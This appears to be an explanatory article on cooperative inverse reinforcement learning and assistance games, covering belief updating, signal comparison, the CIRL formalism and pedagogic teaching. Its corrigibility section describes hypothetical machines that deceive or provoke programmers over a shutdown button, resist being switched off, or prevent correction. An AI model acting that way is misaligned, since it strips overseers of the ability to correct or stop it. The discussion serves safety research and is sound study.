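# Information channels between humans and AI in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

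## What an information channel is in a model of human and assistant

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a human and an AI assistant who share a goal that only the human knows. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in 2016, and a family of related models, called assistance games, has developed since. Much of the interest in these models comes from the safety question of whether an AI system that is unsure what people want will let them correct it and switch it off.

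The human in an assistance game cannot copy her goal into the assistant, so the assistant has to learn about it from what she does or says. What it learns depends on how it interprets her actions and words. An information channel is any act, message or observation that one player can see and whose distribution depends on something the other player knows. For example, her choice from a menu is a channel for information about her tastes only if people with different tastes choose differently.

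### States, actions and hidden facts

The oldest part of the theory is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a single agent acting repeatedly in a world it can fully observe. An MDP consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a rule T(s′ | s, a) for the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy assigns an action to every state. The best policy maximises the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over all time steps t.

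Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates most of his arguments with a coffee-making robot, and it will do here too. The state records whether there is water in the tank and a cup under the spout. The actions are to brew strong coffee, to brew decaf, or to wait. The reward is whatever the resulting cup is worth to the owner. To plan ahead, the robot needs the value of each action, which counts the immediate reward and everything that follows from it:

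Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where the sum runs over next states s′ and V(s′) is the highest Q available in s′.

Suppose the robot does not know which coffee its owner likes. The reward parameter θ describes what she wants, and here it is either "strong" or "decaf". A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this uncertainty with a set of observations and a rule for how likely each observation is in each state. The decision maker sees the observation instead of the state. Hadfield-Menell puts θ into the hidden part of the state and treats the owner's behaviour as the rule that generates observations. Every morning she presses a button on the menu, and her choice gives the robot noisy evidence about θ.

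In a POMDP, the best action usually depends on earlier observations as well as the latest one. The decision maker does not need to store the whole history, however. It can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over what it does not know, and a classic result shows that the best action depends on the history only through this belief. Even so, POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, whereas standard algorithms solve MDPs in polynomial time. In practice, only small POMDPs can be solved exactly.

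### One belief, updated

The robot revises its belief using Bayes' rule. The new probability of each θ is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the observation if that θ were true.

Suppose the robot starts at 50% for strong and 50% for decaf, and the owner has an 80% chance of pressing the button for the coffee she wants. She presses "strong". Multiplying each starting belief by the probability of that press gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for strong and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for decaf. Dividing each by their total of 0.50 gives 80% and 20%. If she presses "strong" again the next day, and her mistakes on different days are independent, the products are 0.64 and 0.04, and the belief in strong rises to about 94%. If she had pressed "decaf" on the second day instead, the robot would be back at 50%.

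Most of this literature takes figures like the 80% from the Boltzmann model of choice, a formula borrowed from statistical physics. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the action's value to her, so she sometimes errs but is more likely to choose better actions. The number β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she presses buttons at random, and as β grows without limit, her chance of error approaches zero. If the right drink is worth 1 more to her than the wrong one, a β of about 1.39 makes her right 80% of the time and a β of about 0.41 makes her right 60% of the time.

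The formula also makes errors rarer as the stakes rise. If β stays at 1.39 and the right drink is worth 3 more than the wrong one, she presses the right button more than 98% of the time. This is plausible for slips of the finger but less so for people who are consistently wrong about something important. The model cannot represent such people, because the best option remains the most likely choice whatever the value of β.

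### What a model has to fix

For each channel a modeller must settle four matters, often without announcing them.

One way channels differ is in who holds the information. In CIRL, the human knows θ and the assistant does not, and both see everything else. In other settings, each can know something useful to the other. For example, a kitchen robot may have detected that the milk is sour before the owner has opened the fridge, while only the owner knows θ.

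A channel is also defined by what the owner can send. She may have two buttons, a full menu, a keyboard, or only her own behaviour around the house. With two buttons, she can distinguish at most two kinds of taste on any one morning.

Sending a message may also lower the sender's payoff, for example by taking time. Showing the robot how to make a proper cup takes the owner ten minutes, while pressing a button takes a second. Economists also classify messages by whether the sender can lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places two standard assumptions at the ends of a continuum. At one end, the sender can withhold information but cannot state a falsehood, as with a document that anyone can check. At the other end, lying does not directly lower the sender's payoff.

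Messages that affect the reward only through what the receiver does in response are called cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows a number and a receiver who must act on it, whose interests differ somewhat. In an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. In every equilibrium of this game, the sender divides the range of possible values into segments and reveals only which segment contains the true value. Under some further conditions, and if both sides settle on the equilibrium with the most segments, the receiver does better as their interests get closer.

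The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) give a small example of why a sender may not always report honestly. The sender sees a number, which is 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, and reports a number to the receiver. The receiver tries to give an answer that matches the true number, but the sender wants the answer to be 3/16 higher. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw 0 would report ¼, because the answer would then miss her ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16.

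The human and the assistant share one reward in an assistance game, so neither has this motive to distort the truth. Wolitzky notes that when interests coincide, there is always an equilibrium that reveals everything. But shared interests don't guarantee good communication, because there is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages are unrelated to the truth and the receiver rightly ignores them.

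The remaining part of a channel is how the receiver interprets what it sees, and most of the problems start there. The mathematics does not fix what a message such as "decaf" means. Hadfield-Menell analyses a case in which the human's acts serve only as messages, and shows that two opposite codes work equally well provided both players use the same one. If the human uses one code and the assistant uses the other, they can get the worst result available.

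An assistant can misread ordinary behaviour too. In another of Hadfield-Menell's examples, the owner keeps to a weekly calorie budget. She usually orders a rich drink and sometimes a light one, depending on what else she plans to eat. The robot's model doesn't include a calorie budget, so it infers that she nearly always wants the rich drink and sometimes presses the wrong button. It begins to "correct" her by serving only rich drinks. The robot's Bayesian calculations are correct, but its model assumes the wrong link between what she wants and what she does. An error of this kind in the assistant's built-in model is called misspecification.

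A POMDP also assumes that the chance of each observation depends on the state of the world and never on what the observer currently believes. This holds for a thermometer but often fails for people. The owner has good reason to spend five minutes explaining her taste to a new robot, but no reason to do so for one that already knows it. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell argued that people who know a robot is watching them will change what they do to be more informative. Once the sender adapts to the receiver, a noisy sensor is no longer a good model of her, and the natural model is a two-player game.

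### When one signal is better than another

Some channels are better than others. If the robot starts from an even prior, one press by the owner who presses the right button 80% of the time moves its belief to 80%. A press by an owner who is right only 60% of the time moves it to 60%.

The 80% signal is better in more than accuracy, because adding noise to it can reproduce the 60% signal. Flipping the 80% owner's button press at random one time in three gives a signal that is right 0.8 × ⅔ + 0.2 × ⅓ = 60% of the time. No amount of randomising turns the 60% signal into the 80% one. Throughout this literature, one signal is called more informative than another if adding noise to the first can produce the second.

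The statistician David Blackwell proved in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) that if adding noise to one signal yields another, the first is at least as useful to every decision maker, whatever the choices and the stakes. He could prove the converse only for two possible states of the world. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gives a proof of the converse that also covers signals with infinitely many possible values, and credits Sherman and Stein with the finite case.

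Many pairs of signals have no ranking. Stanford lecture notes on accounting standards give the example of a system that delivers precise good news and one that delivers precise bad news; which is better depends on the decision. In the kitchen, one light might come on half the time when the owner wants decaf and never when she wants strong coffee, while a second light does the reverse. Neither light's signal can be reproduced from the other's. If serving caffeine by mistake is a serious enough error, the second light is more useful, because the robot can brew decaf unless the light comes on, in which case strong coffee is certain to be right. With the first light, the robot would brew decaf every morning whether or not the light came on, so it would gain nothing from the signal.

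Blackwell's result implies that free information never hurts a single rational decision maker. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* argues that someone with more information can always ignore the extra part and act as before, so the best plan with the signal is at least as good as the best plan without it. If the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the average payoff is 0.5 from guessing with an even prior, 0.6 from following the 60% owner, and 0.8 from following the 80% owner.

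The gain from a channel can be zero. Suppose the robot is already 90% sure that its owner wants strong coffee, and the owner, who presses the correct button 80% of the time, presses "decaf". The robot's belief in strong falls to about 69%, so it still brews strong. It would also brew strong if she pressed "strong", so the channel changes the robot's belief without improving its choice of drink.

The argument assumes that a rational decision maker knows how the signal is generated. A robot that believes a button is 80% reliable when it is right only 40% of the time will earn 0.4 by following it, less than it would by guessing. The argument also assumes that nobody behaves differently because the decision maker has the signal. That assumption may fail when there is a second player, so each game needs its own analysis.

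### Corrigibility and the hope behind assistance games

The message that matters most for safety is the instruction to stop. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the standard account of what it means for an AI system to respond well to that instruction. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least to report the fault. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) says more briefly that corrigibility requires an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

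A machine can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. If its only goal is to maximise cups of coffee served, being switched off scores badly by that goal because it can't serve any coffee while it is off. Soares and colleagues argue that the same holds for almost any fixed goal. Learning that its programmers meant to give it a different goal doesn't help, because the machine judges the proposed change by its current goal.

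Soares and colleagues prove that the obvious fix, giving the machine credit for shutting down when someone presses the button, goes wrong whether the credit is too large or too small. For example, suppose normal operation is worth 10, the programmers press the button half the time, and the machine has some trick that lowers the value of normal operation by 1.

| Credit for shutting down | Expected value if it leaves the button alone | Expected value if it uses the trick |
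|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3, by deceiving the programmers so that they press only 10% of the time |
| 20 | 15 | 18.9, by provoking them so that they press 90% of the time |

With a credit of exactly 10, the machine gains nothing from either trick. One proposal in the paper was to make the machine indifferent to the button in this way, but Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all five of their requirements. They wanted a machine that shuts down on request, has no incentive to prevent the button press, has no incentive to cause it, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal job. Nayebi (2026) restates this list as his definition of corrigibility.

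Assistance games instead leave the assistant uncertain about its goal. Its reward is the human's reward, which it does not know, so a correction from her is evidence about what it is trying to maximise. Hadfield-Menell imagines that the coffee robot has found a black-market supplier of cheap beans. It can buy the beans at once, switch itself off, or show the plan to its owner and let her stop it. If it is certain what the plan is worth to her, it gains nothing by showing it to her. If it is unsure, and expects her to decide according to the plan's true worth, its best option is to let her decide. The off-switch game formalises this as a theorem that holds under certain conditions. The hope throughout the literature is that such an assistant would welcome oversight for its own reasons, without needing a special rule about off switches.

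Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis. He said that building a system as the solution to one at that time would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the available inference methods could not track the relevant uncertainty well enough.

A year before CIRL appeared, Soares and colleagues raised a deeper doubt about whether uncertainty over its goal makes an agent accept correction. They described an agent that must maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans but is unsure what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to be able to correct alarming behaviour by telling it they are unhappy. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better on people, but it would still resist being turned off to stop it drugging them. It is uncertain about the goal and treats what people say as evidence, but its programmers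 made their mistake in the rule that connects evidence to the goal, so it uses their protest only as information about which drug to use.

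## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: the human's actions as the only channel

The drug example depends on the rule that connects evidence to the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which predates CIRL, has a simple rule of this kind. It assumes that a person's behaviour is the best way to get what she wants, and looks for a reward function that would make this true. *Post-mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's look back on this period, describes a naive plan that people discussed: run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour such as the internet, treat the result as human values, and train an AI to maximise it.

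*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in using IRL this way. The first is that a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning can end up wanting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the owner's reward. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the owner is only trying to make coffee, so it leaves no room for her to teach or for the robot to ask questions. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches teaches it poorly. She would do better to show it where she keeps the spare beans, and the robot would do better to ask what the steam button is for.

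### The game

Their alternative treats the owner as a player with reasons to teach. A CIRL game has a human H and an assistant A, which the 2016 paper calls a robot. Formally, it is the tuple

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_A}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The world states, which both players see | Water in the tank, a cup under the spout |
| A_H, A_A | The actions open to the human and to the assistant | She presses a button or fills the tank; it brews strong, brews decaf or waits |
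| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Brewing empties the tank |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters θ | Strong, decaf |
| R(s, a_H, a_A; θ) | The reward that both players receive | What the cup is worth to her, less the trouble she took |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | The joint probability of the starting state and θ | How common each taste is, and in which kitchens |
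| γ | The discount factor | How much she minds waiting |

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each time step, both players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. They receive the same reward and see each other's actions, and then T determines the next state. Later papers often change the order of moves. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, the assistant sees the human's action at each step before choosing its own.

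The prior P₀ is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it and each knows that the other does. It is also correct by construction, because chance draws θ from the same distribution the assistant starts with. The original model therefore doesn't cover an assistant with a wrong prior.

CIRL assumes that the human knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the first assumption and studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning what she wants.

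A solution in the 2016 sense is an optimal policy pair, the best the human and the assistant could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ. Because they share one reward, the human benefits whenever the assistant learns something useful, so the modeller doesn't have to add a bonus for teaching or learning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer must motivate an employee with his own desires. They argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, because designers who could write down the right reward function could program it in. This strong premise is built into CIRL, where the assistant already maximises the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The model therefore does not cover a system whose training gave it some other aim.

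### Why only her actions carry θ

The assistant sees states and actions, but only the starting state and the human's actions can tell it anything new about θ. The starting state can carry some information because P₀ draws it jointly with θ. For example, a kitchen with a jar of decaf on the shelf more often belongs to someone who drinks decaf. The transition rule T does not depend on θ, so the world responds to a given pair of actions in the same way whatever the human wants, and later states add no further information about θ. The assistant's own actions add none either, because they depend only on what it has already seen.

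In the formal definition, the assistant's policy takes only the history of states and actions as input. The reward measures how well the human and the assistant are doing together, but the assistant does not observe it. If it did, it could learn about θ by serving a strong coffee and checking the reward. In some later models, the assistant does observe the reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the assistant sees the reward after each round, so it can learn which responses to the human's actions lead to high rewards even if it never works out why she took those actions.

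The human's action is an input to both the transition function T and the reward function R, so anything she does to inform the assistant may also change the world and reduce the reward. To show that she likes decaf, she may have to make a cup of it. Unless her action is cheap talk, she has to weigh its direct effects against the information it gives the assistant.

As with any channel, what the assistant learns from the human's action depends on what she would have done with a different θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the change in the assistant's belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as on her action. The policy determines how likely that action was under each θ.

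### One planner in place of two

Planning for two players who see different things is usually much harder than planning for one. The general model is the decentralised POMDP, in which several players share a reward but each receives private observations. If each player gets one private yes-or-no observation per round, after 20 rounds each has about a million possible private histories, and a plan has to cover all of them. Each player may also need beliefs about what the other has seen and believes. Planning in this model is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time.

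CIRL is easier because θ is the only private fact, and the human learns it once, at the start. Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper shows that every CIRL game has a corresponding POMDP with a single decision maker and |S|·|Θ| hidden states. For any pair of policies in the game, some policy in this POMDP earns the same discounted sum of rewards.

The proof uses a construction from control theory, which Hadfield-Menell spells out in his thesis. It introduces a coordinator that sees everything both players see but does not see θ. At each step, the coordinator announces an action for the assistant and a decision rule for the human. The decision rule is a lookup table listing an action for each possible θ, such as "press the left button if you want strong and the right button if you want decaf". The human looks up her own θ and acts. Because the coordinator wrote the table, it can update its belief about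 θ from her action.

Planning through the coordinator does not lower the best reward the human and assistant can achieve. The assistant has no private information, so the coordinator can work out what the assistant would have done, and the assistant can simulate the coordinator. At any point in the game, the human's policy is a table from θ to actions, which the coordinator could have announced. With four kitchen states and two tastes, the coordinator faces eight hidden states, however many mornings have passed.

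The corollary is that some optimal policy pair depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ, plus θ itself for the human. This follows because the decision maker in a POMDP needs to remember only its belief. Such a summary of the history is a sufficient statistic. The human can also compute the assistant's belief if she knows how the assistant interprets her actions, since she knows the prior and has seen everything the assistant has seen.

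Even with Theorem 1, the problem is still hard to solve because the coordinator has far more options than either player. At each step, it chooses one of |A_A| actions for the assistant and one of |A_H|^|Θ| tables for the human. With ten drinks, ten buttons and ten possible tastes, that makes 100 billion combinations. Later methods avoid listing all the tables.

Even very short games are hard to solve exactly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider rounds in which the human sees her current θ and acts once, and the assistant then responds once. With ten tastes, ten buttons and ten drinks, there are 10²⁰ policy pairs. They prove that no learning method with a practical (polynomial) amount of computation per round can guarantee, in the long run, more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best fixed pair's reward. The proof assumes that the complexity classes RP and NP differ, as most theorists believe.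 This is a worst-case limit, so particular games may be much easier.

They also give methods that reach the 63% guarantee, partly by treating the assistant's policy as a menu of action pairs. Once the human knows how the assistant will respond to each of her actions, she picks the best pair for her θ. Adding a pair to a longer menu helps no more than adding it to a shorter one, and algorithms can exploit these diminishing returns. Learning is faster if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets her specify a whole new policy for the assistant through a sequence of actions. The shortfall over T rounds then grows roughly as √T instead of T^(3/4), or 100 instead of 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

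Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that using the coordinator reduction as a central computation assumes that someone can program both players, and that this is clearly infeasible for the human. They suggest that the computed policies might still help train people to be better teachers.

### Paperclips and staples

A small example in the 2016 paper shows how the human's actions can serve both purposes. The human and the assistant make paperclips and staples, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the human values a paperclip relative to a staple. If together they make p paperclips and q staples, the reward is θp + (1 − θ)q. The assistant starts with a uniform prior over θ.

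The human acts first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends. The 2016 paper calls this kind of game an apprenticeship game because it has a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which the assistant acts alone.

The assistant receives no more information in the deployment phase. Because the reward is linear in θ, the assistant's choice depends only on the mean of its belief about θ. Suppose first that the human ignores the assistant and maximises the value of her own two items, which researchers call demonstration by expert. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each if it equals 0.5.

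If the assistant sees two staples, its belief about θ becomes uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Making 90 staples is then worth 67.5 on average, compared with 50 for the mixed batch and 22.5 for 90 paperclips, so it makes 90 staples. By symmetry, if it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes the mixed batch, which is worth 50, compared with 45 for 90 of either item.

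These responses give her a menu:

| She makes | The assistant makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

When θ = 0.49, if she considered only her own items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, and the total including the assistant's staples would be 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, but the assistant switches to the mixed batch and the total rises to 51. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.10 on the assistant's.

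The mixed row beats the staples row when 51 is greater than 92(1 − θ), or when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). It beats the paperclips row when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). Her best response is therefore to make one of each when θ is between these values. The assistant has no reason to change its responses. After two staples, the mean of its belief is now about 0.22, which favours staples even more strongly, and after one of each, the mean is still 0.5.

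Averaging the total over the uniform prior shows how much each way of behaving is worth:

| What happens | Expected total |
|---|---|
| The assistant ignores her and makes 50 of each | 51.50 |
| She makes one of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3 | 68.11 |
| She acts as if alone | 69.00 |
| She makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 | 69.27 |
| The assistant sees θ directly | 69.28 |

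The gain from teaching is 25/92, or about 0.27, which is less than half a percent of the total. Ordinary behaviour already provides most of the useful information, since an assistant that learns from it adds 17.5 to the total. Teaching closes nearly all of the small gap that remains between this assistant and one that observes θ directly. Sending the "one of each" signal too freely is worse than not teaching at all, because the assistant then makes the mixed batch for people with fairly strong preferences.

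Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the example to prove a point of principle, so the size of the gain doesn't matter. If an assistant assumes it is watching an expert who ignores it, the human's best response can be to stop behaving like that expert. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption. The violation is harmless in this example, because an assistant that sees one of each and wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 still makes the batch she wants. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such mistakes will be harmless elsewhere.

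### Demonstrations on a grid

The 2016 paper also includes a simulated experiment in which teaching made a much larger difference. A human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time while the learning algorithm observes. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward depends on a few landmarks, whose positions both players know. The weights in θ represent how much the human likes or dislikes being near each landmark, and each weight is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

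The robot used a standard IRL algorithm that assumes a noisily optimal human. Two computer programs took turns in the human's role, so no people took part. The "expert" program collected as much reward as it could during the demonstration. The "instructive" program chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) adds up the path's closeness to each landmark, and φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with that θ. The first term is the reward earned along the path, and the second penalises a path that would mislead the robot. η sets the balance between them. In one illustrated case, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else, whereas the instructive program visited both areas of high reward.

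The experimenters tested both programs on the same 500 random values of θ, once with three landmarks and once with ten. Their main measure was regret, the reward that the robot lost by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in his thesis:

| | Regret, 3 landmarks | Regret, 10 landmarks | Error in estimated θ, 3 landmarks | Error in estimated θ, 10 landmarks |
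|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | 11.3 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Instructive demonstration | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 13.3 |

With ten landmarks, regret fell by almost three quarters even though the estimate of θ improved only slightly. The robot apparently learned the parts of θ that mattered for choosing a route and stayed wrong about much of the rest.

A follow-up varied how reliable the robot assumed the human to be, which β sets in the Boltzmann model. The instructive program did best when the robot assumed intermediate reliability. A robot that expects random steering learns nothing from any path. When the robot expects perfect steering, many values of θ predict the same path, so the human cannot signal which one is hers.

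The experiment is now ten years old, and its conditions favoured the teacher. The instructive program had access to both θ and the algorithm that would interpret its path, but few real users would know both. Regret measured only how well the robot steered after the lesson, so it excluded any reward the teacher gave up during the lesson.

### What keeping the channel open adds

In CIRL, reward learning can be described as an apprenticeship game, an assistance game in which communication ends before the assistant acts. The learner first collects evidence about what people want, then settles on an estimate and acts on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, broadly follows this pattern. People compare a system's answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and training pushes the system towards answers that score well. In *AssistanceZero*,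 Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that assistance games avoid important drawbacks of RLHF, such as incentives for deceptive behaviour, though researchers had explored the games only in simple settings.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues, makes this comparison. According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, it shows that a CIRL-style assistant could satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning algorithms. The best policy pair does at least as well with the channel open as with it closed, provided the human can choose to do nothing, because both players could still behave as if communication had ended.

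The gain comes from what the assistant does while it is still unsure. Suppose the coffee robot has water for only one cup and thinks strong and decaf are equally likely. The right cup is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and every minute of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. If the owner will never say more, the robot should brew at once, for an expected value of 0.5. But if there is a 50% chance each minute that she will tell it what she wants, waiting is worth about 0.82. Waiting is worse than brewing at once if that chance is below one in nine. At 5% per minute, waiting is worth only about 0.31.

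Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove a general result of this kind using Shah and colleagues' version of the game. In their setup, the human does nothing until a random time, then reveals her whole reward function. Until then, the best assistant balances the reward it expects under its prior against its ability to pursue a wide range of possible goals later. They give the everyday example of staff in an empty restaurant, who prepare for many possible orders because they don't know who will come in.

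If the human has a fixed probability p of speaking at each step, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p)·E[R(s)] + p·E[V*(s)]

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. Both averages run over the possible reward functions. V*(s) is the most that the assistant could earn from state s onwards once it knew the true one. When p is close to 0, almost all the weight falls on the average reward, and the assistant behaves like a reward learner in its deployment phase. A larger p gives it more reason to avoid steps that would spoil the outcome under some other goal.

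In this model, the assistant's actions do not affect when the human speaks, so the assistant cannot silence her. Turner and colleagues warn that this may not hold when people share an environment with the system. An agent that seeks to preserve its ability to achieve goals might then prevent people from correcting it, or wander too far away for them to reach it.

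## How human and assistant come to agree on what an action means

In the model of Turner and colleagues, the human eventually reveals her whole reward function, and the assistant cannot misunderstand her. In CIRL, she can communicate only through her actions. To interpret an action, the assistant needs to know her policy, which it cannot see. The coordinator in the 2016 proof avoids this problem by choosing her policy for her. A real assistant has to guess her policy, and she has to guess which policy it has assumed.

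The assistant needs a belief about θ. To predict the assistant, the human needs a belief about that belief, the assistant then needs a belief about the human's belief, and so on without end. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* that the 2016 solution escapes this regress only if both players are rational and can coordinate perfectly before the game starts. They borrowed a different solution from cognitive science.

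### Teaching and interpreting in one equation

Psychologists had modelled a teacher who picks examples to move a learner's belief towards the truth, and a learner who knows she is doing so. They solved for a fixed point, where the way of teaching and the way of interpreting are consistent with each other, rather than tracing each guess about the other's guesses. Fisac and colleagues changed the teacher's aim to maximising the reward she shares with the assistant, so she teaches only to the extent that informing the assistant increases that reward.

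She is Boltzmann-rational, and chooses action a_H with probability proportional to

exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_A; θ))

Here b is the assistant's current belief, a_A is its action, and Q is the reward the human and assistant can expect to share if the human takes action a_H. The assistant uses the same formula for the likelihood in Bayes' rule. This makes the calculation circular, because Q depends on how the assistant will interpret the human's action, and that interpretation depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game and, at each step, find a Q and an updating rule that are consistent with each other.

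Researchers call this human pedagogic and this assistant pragmatic. A literal human pursues her goal without regard to what the assistant might learn, and a literal assistant assumes she is doing so. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) points out that the human in this scheme chooses with some randomness, as people do in models of human communication, but the assistant always takes the action with the highest expected value.

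In one simulated kitchen, the human wants soup, but the assistant initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn she does nothing. A literal assistant never works out that she wants soup. A pragmatic assistant infers that she would have added spinach by now if she wanted salad, and the two finish the soup. Her actions are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from how the assistant interprets them.

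Fisac and colleagues also computed how often the pair cooks the right dish when there are four possible recipes and the assistant starts with no idea which one she wants:

| Human's reliability | Literal human and assistant | Pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

In every cell, the simulated human exactly follows the assistant's model of her. The figures therefore measure the value of a shared understanding, but they don't show whether an assistant and a real person would have one.

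The equations can also have several fixed points, because a code and its opposite can both satisfy them. If the human expects the assistant to fetch a red object when she presses a blue button, she does best to press blue when she wants red. People usually settle on the obvious pairing, which game theorists call a focal point. Fisac and colleagues thought assistants would need to account for this habit, but left how to do so to later work.

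### A cheaper way to plan

The coordinator's lookup tables are what pushed its options to 100 billion per step in the example with ten drinks. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a planner can ignore nearly all of these tables. A plan for the assistant already specifies how it will respond to each of her actions. Since the human knows θ, the planner can work out which action would serve her best under that plan, and fill it in. The value of a plan in state s with parameter θ becomes

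V(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max over a_H of Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A) V′(s′, θ)

where V′ is the value of whatever the plan prescribes after a_H. The planner now chooses only among the assistant's own actions, so the 100 billion options shrink to ten. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. On a small cooking game with three recipes, the computing time fell from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs took 0.16 seconds.

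The same change lets the planner handle a human who makes mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over her possible actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each. Her choices can follow any rule that depends only on her Q-values, such as the Boltzmann rule. This only partly relaxes the assumption that she is rational, because her Q-values still take the assistant's future responses into account and the assistant still has to know the rule that produces her errors.

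The solutions can be odd. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich, made from meat and two portions of bread, or a soup, made from meat, bread and two portions of tomato. A literal human who wants the sandwich starts on the meat or the bread, but both also go in the soup. In the optimal solution she stands idle, which wastes a turn but signals the sandwich most clearly, because she would have started on the tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

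Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study to see whether people teach in this way. Twelve participants cooked two-step dishes with a pragmatic and a literal virtual assistant. Over all the tasks, the pragmatic assistant was more successful, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). It was clearly better only with five possible recipes, the hardest condition. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it. But the experimenters had told them which assistant would interpret their actions as teaching, and ten of them had a technical background. The pilot suggests that such people can teach an assistant when they know it will interpret their actions this way, but it doesn't show that people in general do so unprompted.

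### The ceiling on literal interpretation

Even with the cheaper update, planning over beliefs remains too slow for an assistant that must respond in real time. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac look for games in which the chain of guesses can stop early. Their assistant reasons through four players, and each one after the first responds to the one before:

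| Player | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| H0, literal human | Works towards her goal as if she were alone |
| R1, literal assistant | Assumes she is H0, updates its belief and responds, with occasional errors |
| H2, pedagogic human | Predicts R1's response to each of her actions and favours the action with the best joint result |
| R3, pragmatic assistant | Assumes she is H2, updates its belief and takes the best action |

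Only R3 acts in the world, and the other three are models inside its calculation. To keep that calculation short, R3 values each outcome as if the assistant will know the goal from the next step on. This usually overestimates the value, but the estimate is exact when the human's next action identifies the goal.

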